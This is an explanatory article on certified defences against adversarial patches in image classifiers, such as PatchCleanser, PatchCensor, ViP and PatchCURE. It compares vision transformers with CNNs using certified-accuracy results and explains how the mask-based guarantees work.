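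Under the simple test, an image needs an original lead of more than $4\Delta$ to keep its certificate through an attack, because the patch can cut the lead by $2\Delta$ and what remains must still be more than $2\Delta$. With 19-pixel strips and a 32-pixel patch, $4\Delta$ is 200 of the 224 votes, so a vote of 213 to 11 is enough, but 212 to 12 is not.

Few images meet such a strict condition. Zhou, Wei and colleagues found that a voting defence could guarantee both the correct prediction and a certificate after any attack for 30.5% of ImageNet images with 16-pixel patches, and for 12.1% with 32-pixel patches. Their own masking method raised these figures to 38.7% and 15.6%.

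## Does the architecture still matter when the certificate works with any classifier?

Architecture still matters, although training often matters more. Voting defences need a model that can recognise an object from a thin strip of the image. Masking defences hide only a small part of the image and show the classifier the rest, so they work with an ordinary classifier of any design. In most tests of the same masking defence on both architectures, the defence certified more images with transformers than with CNNs. Training the CNN on masked images removed much of that lead.

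### How PatchCleanser finds the right answer

PatchCleanser, the defence by Xiang and colleagues, covers parts of the image with blank squares called masks. The defender doesn't know where the patch is, so the masks are arranged to leave no gaps: wherever a patch of the expected size lands, at least one mask hides all of it. For an image of side $n$, a patch of side $p$ and $k$ mask positions in each direction, the step between masks $s$ and the side of each mask $m$ are

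$$s=\left\lceil\frac{n-p+1}{k}\right\rceil,\qquad m=p+s-1 .$$

With a 224-pixel image, a 32-pixel patch and six mask positions in each direction, the masks are 64 pixels wide and move in steps of 33 pixels. This gives 36 masks, each hiding about 8% of the image. Masks only as large as the patch would hide less, but the defence would need 37,249 of them.

When an image arrives, PatchCleanser works in up to three steps:

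1. It classifies the image once under each of the 36 masks. If all the predictions agree, it returns that label.
2. If they disagree, it looks at each mask whose prediction differs from the majority. It leaves that mask in place and adds each of the 36 masks in turn as a second one. If the prediction never changes, it returns that label.
3. If no minority label survives this test, it returns the majority label.

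Suppose a patch makes the model classify a photograph of a dog as a cat. If only one of the 36 masks hides the whole patch, a simple vote would go to "cat" by 35 to 1. But the single "dog" prediction triggers a second round, in which the defence adds a second mask. The first mask already hides the patch, so the model should keep predicting "dog" wherever the second mask goes. If another first mask leaves the patch visible and the model predicts "fox", one of the second masks will hide the patch and change the prediction to "dog", so the defence discards "fox".

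The proof needs one condition, which is that the model labels the clean image correctly under every pair of masks. With 36 masks, that means 630 pairs plus the 36 single masks, or 666 predictions. If all of them are correct, no patch of the expected size can make the defence return a wrong label:

- The first round can't agree on a wrong label, because the mask that hides the patch gives the right one.
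- A wrong minority label can't survive the second round, because one of the second masks hides the patch. The model then sees exactly what it would see in the clean image under the same two masks, and answers correctly.
- The defence can't fall back on a wrong majority label, because the right label would then be in the minority. It would survive the second round, and the defence would already have returned it.

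As with voting, this argument doesn't depend on how the model reacts to a visible patch, and an image that fails the test may still be safe. Checking the condition requires the true label, so certified accuracy measures performance on a test set and doesn't guarantee safety for a particular unlabelled image in use.

### What happens when only the classifier changes?

Xiang and colleagues ran PatchCleanser with three classifiers: a 50-layer ResNet, a ViT-B/16 and ResMLP, which cuts images into tiles but has no attention. They tested each with ordinary training and with mask training, which blanked out two random 128 by 128 pixel squares in each training image. These are the certified accuracies for patches covering 2% of the image on ImageNet and Flowers-102, and 2.4% on the other datasets:

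| Dataset | ResNet, ordinary | ViT, ordinary | ResMLP, ordinary | ResNet, mask training | ViT, mask training | ResMLP, mask training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 41.6% | 59.4% | 53.1% | 53.0% | 62.1% | 53.8% |
| CIFAR-10 | 39.4% | 77.5% | 62.0% | 78.8% | 89.1% | 78.0% |
| CIFAR-100 | 18.8% | 54.2% | 32.6% | 53.6% | 69.2% | 50.6% |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 0.9% | 18.4% | 8.8% | 65.3% | 71.7% | 57.0% |
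| Flowers-102 | 61.0% | 96.3% | 60.3% | 84.8% | 98.0% | 79.2% |

The ViT came first on every dataset, with either kind of training. But mask training cut its lead over the ResNet by about half on ImageNet and by more than half on the other four. On CIFAR-10, for example, the lead fell from 38 points to 10.

The ViT was also more accurate on clean images, but this explains little of its lead. With mask training, its clean accuracy on ImageNet was 83.9%, compared with 81.6% for the ResNet. Of the images it classified correctly, PatchCleanser certified 74% with the ViT and 65% with the ResNet. At the ResNet's rate, the ViT would have certified about 54.5% of all images, so its better clean accuracy accounts for roughly 1.5 points of the nine-point gap in certified accuracy.

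Cutting the image into tiles doesn't seem to explain the lead either. ResMLP also does this, and after mask training it was slightly ahead of the ResNet on ImageNet and behind it on the other datasets. Xiang and colleagues think the ViT did best because transformers cope better with masked pixels, as the early occlusion studies found. That is plausible, but the nine-point lead doesn't isolate the effect of attention, because ViT-B/16 also has more than three times as many parameters as a 50-layer ResNet and the two models started from different published weights.

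Training can change certified accuracy by much more than the differences between the models in the table. In *Certified Defense against Adversarial Patches on Traffic Signs via Mask-Aware Training*, Saxena, Verma and colleagues (2026) applied PatchCleanser to GTSRB, a dataset of German traffic signs. Normally trained classifiers had certified accuracies of only 1.7% to 4.8%, because one mask can hide the small symbol that distinguishes one sign from another. The researchers then trained on images covered by random pairs of the defence's own masks, placed more often over the centre of the sign. This raised a ResNet-50's certified accuracy from 4.8% to 60.0% without any change to the defence or its proof.

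Even a well-trained model can't recognise an object that a mask hides completely. On ImageNet, PatchCleanser with a ViT certified more images when the object was large. It certified every test image in some classes, such as hamsters, but only 4% of the images of Appenzellers, a dog breed.

### Raising an alarm instead of giving an answer

PatchCleanser and the voting defences offer certified recovery, meaning that the system returns the right label despite the patch. Certified detection is a weaker guarantee that, for a certified image, the system either returns the right label or raises an alarm, so an attacker may be able to set off the alarm every time.

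The test for detection is also easier to pass, because the model's predictions only have to agree under each single mask, not under pairs of masks.

PatchCensor, by Huang and colleagues, is a method for detecting adversarial patches. A 32-pixel patch can touch at most three 16-pixel tiles in each direction, so PatchCensor runs the classifier 144 times, each time blocking attention to a different 3 by 3 square of tiles. It raises an alarm unless every run gives the same prediction as the classifier does with nothing blocked.

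With an ordinary pretrained ViT and 32-pixel patches, 26.5% of clean ImageNet photographs would have set off a false alarm. Among the photographs that passed, the prediction was right 91% of the time. PatchCensor's reported clean accuracy of 81.8% is calculated without counting the alarms, so it equals the accuracy of the undefended model.

The absence of an alarm doesn't prove that an image is safe, either. Huang and colleagues give the example of a mud turtle photograph. Without a patch, 69 predictions were for "mud turtle" and 53 for "terrapin", so the system would have raised an alarm. An attacker then added a patch that turned all 122 predictions into "terrapin", and the system accepted the wrong answer. The guarantee still holds, since the clean photograph had never passed the test. But it covers only a share of test images, and a user can't tell whether it covers a new one.

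#### The same transformer with different training

*ViP*, by Li, Zhang and Xie, treats detection and recovery as two versions of one method. It drops a few tokens at a time and requires the predictions to agree for detection, or drops most of the tokens and counts votes for recovery. The recovery version uses the same kind of certificate as Salman and colleagues.

Their detection results show how much training matters when the architecture stays the same. They compared the ViT used in PatchCensor with a DeiT of the same design and a ViT pretrained as a masked autoencoder, which learns by reconstructing hidden tiles. None had extra training for the defence:

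| Training of the Base-size ViT | Clean accuracy | Certified detection, one patch | Certified detection, two patches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original ViT | 81.8% | 67.2% | 12.5% |
| DeiT | 81.9% | 71.4% | 26.4% |
| Masked autoencoder | 83.7% | 74.6% | 33.3% |

Each patch could be up to 33 pixels wide. The first two models are almost equally accurate on clean images, but DeiT certified four percentage points more images with one patch and more than twice as many with two. Li and colleagues attribute the difference to DeiT's data augmentation, though the original ViT was also pretrained on more data.

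Two patches are much harder to hide than one because they may be far apart. Li and colleagues treat opposite edges of the image as if they were joined, so one window can wrap around and cover both patches. On a 14 by 14 grid of tiles, two 3 by 3 blocks always fit inside a 10 by 10 window. The model must therefore give the same answer with about half the image missing, wherever the window falls.

A faster test for one patch hides whole columns of tiles instead of square blocks. It lowered the best model's certified detection from 74.6% to 70.6%. For smaller patches, it cut the time per image from 0.92 to 0.11 seconds.

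### Masking features to save time

PatchCleanser is slow because it runs the whole classifier on each masked copy of the image. With 36 masks, it took 672 milliseconds to classify an image with a ViT, compared with 17 for the undefended model. Using only four masks cut this to 79 milliseconds, but the masks had to be much larger, and certified accuracy fell from 62.2% to 44.3%.

*PatchCURE* (Xiang, Wu and colleagues, 2023) saves time by masking the network's internal features instead of the image. It splits the classifier in two, runs the first part only once, and applies PatchCleanser's two rounds of masking to that part's output, so only the second part has to run again for each mask.

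This would fail with an ordinary transformer, because a patch could affect every token in the first layer. The first part therefore needs small receptive fields. If each feature sees $r$ pixels in one direction and neighbouring features start $s$ pixels apart, a patch $p$ pixels wide can affect at most

$$\left\lceil\frac{p+r-1}{s}\right\rceil$$

features in that direction. The masks have to cover all of them, and the proof then works as before.

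Xiang and colleagues allow attention only within separate groups of tiles in the transformer version. A group of 2 by 2 tiles covers 32 by 32 pixels, so a 32-pixel patch can touch at most two of the seven groups in each direction. They use BagNet for the CNN version, the modified ResNet-50 in which each feature depends on only a small square of the image.

Where the network is split determines the balance between speed and accuracy. If the first part contains all 12 attention layers, only a final step that takes very little compute has to be repeated. One such version, whose tiles formed strips 32 pixels wide, classified 190 images per second, almost as many as an undefended ViT-B (192), with 78.3% clean accuracy and 44.2% certified accuracy on ImageNet. ECViT-B, the voting defence, reached 41.7% certified accuracy but classified only about two images per second. Splitting the same network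 after nine layers raised clean accuracy to 80.0% and certified accuracy to 46.7%, but reduced the speed to 58 images per second.

### How do the backbones compare across defences?

The table lists results for the transformers and CNNs used as backbones in the defences. Certified accuracies are comparable only between rows with the same dataset, patch size and type of guarantee. For detection, clean accuracy does not account for false alarms.

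| Defence | Dataset | Patch size | Guarantee | Backbone | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PatchCleanser | ImageNet | 2% | recovery | ViT-B/16 | 83.9% | 62.1% |
| PatchCleanser | ImageNet | 2% | recovery | ResNet, 50 layers | 81.6% | 53.0% |
| PatchCURE, most robust | ImageNet | 2% | recovery | ViT-B/16 | 82.5% | 61.6% |
| PatchCURE, fast | ImageNet | 2% | recovery | ViT-B/16, 32-pixel groups | 71.3% | 46.8% |
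| PatchCURE, fast | ImageNet | 2% | recovery | BagNet, 33-pixel squares | 70.8% | 42.2% |
| PatchCensor | ImageNet | 2% | detection | ViT-B/16 | 81.8% | 67.2% |
| Minority Reports, adapted | ImageNet | 2% | detection | ResNet-50 | 80.6% | 56.0% |
| ViP | ImageNet | 2% | detection | ViT-B/16, masked autoencoder | 83.7% | 74.6% |
| PatchCensor, fine-tuned | CIFAR-10 | 25% | detection | ViT-B/16 | 98.8% | 55.9% |
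| Minority Reports, adapted and fine-tuned | CIFAR-10 | 25% | detection | ResNet-50 | 95.6% | 65.6% |

The two fast versions of PatchCURE, one built on a transformer and the other on a BagNet, are useful to compare because they have similar clean accuracy and receptive fields of almost the same size. The transformer was slightly faster, and its certified accuracy was 4.6 points higher. But it had been pretrained as a masked autoencoder, while the BagNet was trained from scratch. That kind of pretraining helped transformers in ViP's tests, so it could explain some or all of the gap.

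Minority Reports is an older detection method for CNNs. Huang and colleagues adapted it to use the same mask positions as PatchCensor, and the transformer led by 11 points on ImageNet. On CIFAR-10, the result depended on fine-tuning. With patches covering a quarter of the image, the transformer led by 48.5% to 18.5% before fine-tuning. After both models were fine-tuned on images with missing regions, the ResNet led by almost ten points. It also led when patches covered 18.4% of the image, but trailed for smaller patches. The researchers infer that a CNN trained for missing regions can be more robust than a ViT on a simpler dataset.

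#### The strongest recent results

PatchCleanser's 62.1% is the highest certified recovery figure for 2% patches on ImageNet among these studies. It comes from the defence's original paper, which used a ViT pretrained on a larger version of ImageNet. Xiang and colleagues measured 61.1% without the extra data, and their own most robust version reached 61.6%.

Research from 2025 still treats this approach as the best available. *PatchDEMUX* (2025), which extends certified defences to images with several correct labels, calls PatchCleanser the state of the art for single labels. Zhou and colleagues, in their work on CostCert, likewise found that masking defences had overtaken voting defences at certifying the top class. *CertMask* (2025) proposes a theoretically optimal way to cover the image with masks, so PatchCleanser may no longer be the best.

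Most of this work uses transformers by default. Zhou and colleagues chose a ViT for MRCert, their 2026 masking method, because it had given the best results in many earlier certified defences. The main recent CNN result, 60.0% for the ResNet-50 trained on traffic signs, can't be compared with results on ImageNet.

It is therefore unclear how well a modern CNN could do. A fair test would give a ConvNeXt and a ViT of the same size the same masked pretraining, then train both on images covered by pairs of PatchCleanser's masks. ConvNeXt V2 would be a natural choice for the CNN because it is already pretrained to fill in hidden parts of images.

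### What the guarantees assume

A masking certificate is valid only if the masks can hide the patch, so the defender must set an upper limit on the patch's size. Setting this limit higher than necessary lowers certified accuracy somewhat but keeps the guarantee. Patches larger than the limit are not covered.

Larger patches also require larger masks, which leave less of the object visible. With a ViT and 36 masks, PatchCleanser's certified accuracy on ImageNet fell to 46.1% for patches of 64 by 64 pixels and 20.5% for patches of 112 by 112 pixels, a quarter of the image.

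The patch's shape also matters, because a long, thin patch can stick out from under a square mask. Xiang and colleagues found six mask shapes that together cover every rectangle of up to 1% of the image. In a test on 500 images, using all six lowered certified accuracy to 49.8%, from 68.2% for squares alone.

The standard certificate also covers only one patch. To handle two, PatchCleanser must treat every pair of masks as a single mask, and the model must classify the image correctly under every combination of four. With 36 masks, there are 58,905 combinations of four different masks. On the same 500 images, certified accuracy was 45.8% against two patches of 1% each, compared with 63.2% against a single patch of 2%.

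These guarantees apply to the complete defence and don't make the classifier inside it robust. Xiang and colleagues attacked an undefended ViT on 1,000 ImageNet photographs. An attack with 100 steps at one random location reduced its accuracy to 1.7%, and a stronger attack with 200 steps at each of ten locations reduced it to zero. With PatchCleanser, accuracy under the stronger attack was 69.9%, and the certificate guaranteed at least 63.6% against any patch of the permitted size.
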